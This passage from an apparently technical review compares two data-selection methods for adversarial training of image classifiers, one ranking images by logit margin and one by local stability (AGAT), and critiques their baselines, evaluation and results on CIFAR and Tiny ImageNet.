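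### Selection by logit margin and by local stability

Two later studies choose images within each batch as training proceeds, so the ranking follows changes in the network. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, used the logit margin, measured from the true class. An image's chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (|logit margin| + c),

where c is a small constant. For four images with margins of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, the chances of being drawn first are about 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%. Because the formula ignores the sign of the margin, it also gives a low chance to images that the network gets badly wrong. Selection is random for the first two epochs, when the margins are unreliable.

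They also tried choosing images by gradient alignment, which compares the gradient of each image's loss, taken with respect to the network's weights, to the average gradient for the batch. Images whose gradients are most similar to the average are most likely to be chosen. The score therefore estimates how much an image contributes to the current direction of training, not how close it is to the boundary.

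With a quarter of each CIFAR-10 batch attacked at 8/255, a ResNet-18 had these accuracies under 40-step PGD:

| Images attacked during training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| All | 38.0% |
| A random quarter | 30.2% |
| A quarter chosen by gradient alignment | 32.2% |
| A quarter chosen by logit margin | 40.3% |

Using logit margin to choose which images to attack gave the best results, better even than attacking every image. It cut training time by 22%, from 256 minutes to 199, though the cut expected from counting passes was about two thirds.

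The second study, *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, introduces a method called AGAT, which selects images by how much the network's output changes when the image does. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of B images.
2. Make one randomly altered copy x̃ of each image x, for example by flipping it, shifting it or erasing part of it.
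3. Run both versions through the network and compute the score r(x) = ‖z(x) − z(x̃)‖₂ / (‖x − x̃‖₂ + η), where z is the list of logits and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Attack the images with the highest scores, either 20% or 30% of the batch, using PGD.
5. Add up the losses on the attacked images, add λ times the losses on the unaltered remainder, and divide by B.
6. Update the network's weights to reduce this total.

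The score is a rough estimate of local sensitivity, which the logit margin leaves out. Image A, from the section on confidence, had twice the logit margin of image B but eight times the sensitivity, and only A was attackable at 8/255. Selecting by logit margin would favour B, while an accurate sensitivity score would favour A. But sensitivity alone would give A the same priority as an equally sensitive image with ten times its logit margin, even though their estimated input margins would be 0.01 and 0.10. Dividing the logit margin by the sensitivity would distinguish these two images, but neither study tests this ratio.

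To justify AGAT, the paper proves that a network can have a large logit margin and a low loss on an image and still be extremely sensitive to small changes in it. But the proof uses a linear classifier with two classes, where the logit margin ranks every input correctly. The theorem therefore shows that a large margin doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that ranking by margin picks the wrong images.

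These are the accuracies under 50-step PGD with 20% of each batch attacked, averaged over three runs:

| Images attacked during training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.1% | 14.2% | 8.8% |
| Random selection | 32.0% | 10.2% | 8.8% |
| Highest loss | 29.5% | 13.2% | 7.7% |
| Logit margin | 31.9% | 12.8% | 5.9% |
| AGAT | 38.5% | 18.3% | 12.9% |

AGAT did best on all three datasets, although on MNIST it was slightly below full adversarial training (93.5% against 93.9%). The method based on loss doesn't predict anything, because it attacks the whole batch before choosing which images to learn from. The paper discusses entropy but doesn't test it.

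### Why the two studies disagree about the logit margin

On CIFAR-10, selecting by logit margin beat random selection by ten percentage points in the first study but did not beat it in the second. The methods differ in how they weight the loss as well as in the score. Ye and colleagues average the adversarial loss over only the selected images, so when a quarter of the batch is selected, each attacked image counts four times as much as it would in AGAT's formula. If the second study kept this loss for the logit margin, it compared whole training methods rather than only ways of choosing images.

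The running times also suggest that the methods were implemented differently. In the second study, selection by logit margin took 99 minutes on CIFAR-10, while full adversarial training, which attacks every image, took 19. Computing a logit margin takes one forward pass, so the score can't account for the extra time. Full adversarial training took 37 minutes on CIFAR-100, although the two datasets have the same number of training images, of the same size. AGAT took about 16 minutes on each. Perhaps full adversarial training ran for fewer epochs on CIFAR-10, which would make it an unfairly weak baseline there.

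The baselines in the two selection studies are weak. In the comparison of weighting methods, ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 reached 48.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. In the selection studies, it reached only 38.0% and 36.1% under PGD, which is usually an easier test. Neither selection method came close to 48.0% either. The gains may therefore show only that selection helps a network learn faster early in training, not that it would help a fully trained one.

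Both studies report robustness only under PGD, although Ye and colleagues mention AutoAttack in their set-up. GAIRAT and MAIL also appeared to improve robustness under PGD, but both did worse than ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack. MAIL is especially relevant to selection by logit margin because it also concentrates on images with small margins. Another reason to doubt the first study's attack is that its standard-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 11.6% accuracy at 8/255, while the corresponding network in the second study kept none.

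### Attackable images and useful ones

Even a reliable gain in robustness would be only indirect evidence of how well a score predicts which images are easiest to flip, because those images need not be the best ones to train on. A mislabelled photograph may lie close to the boundary, but training on attacked copies of it reinforces the wrong label. A network probably learns less from twenty nearly identical fragile images than from twenty different ones. As GAIRAT showed, giving fragile images too much weight can also make the others easier to attack.

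Losch and colleagues measured more directly how useful different training examples are. They trained ten CIFAR-10 networks, attacking the images of only one class in each, and tested the other nine classes with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Accuracy on the other classes was 37.8% when the training attacks were on cats and 17.1% when they were on cars. Similarity between classes didn't explain the pattern. Cars look more like trucks than birds do, but the network trained with attacks on birds classified 56% of attacked trucks correctly, compared with 35% for the one trained with attacks on cars.

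A class's vulnerability to attack explains much better how well training on it protects other classes. Under full adversarial training, cats were the easiest class to attack, with 41% accuracy, and cars the hardest, with 85%. Across the ten classes, the Spearman correlation between this accuracy and the protection given to other classes is about −0.97. This is partly because each test leaves out the attacked class, so the network trained on attacked cats isn't tested on cats, the class with the lowest accuracy. But under full adversarial training, leaving out cats instead of cars raises the average by only about 5 percentage points, much less than the observed difference of 21.

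For whole classes of CIFAR-10, the most attackable images were also the most useful to attack during training. The link may be weaker for individual images, especially on complex datasets, where Losch and colleagues found less advantage in choosing difficult examples. One could test it directly by measuring every training image's input margin with a strong attack, then training on the images with the smallest margins. If that subset produced no more robustness than a random one, a predictor's success at choosing training images would be little evidence of how well it finds attackable ones. None of the selection experiments on logit margins, local stability or the vulnerability classifier includes this control.
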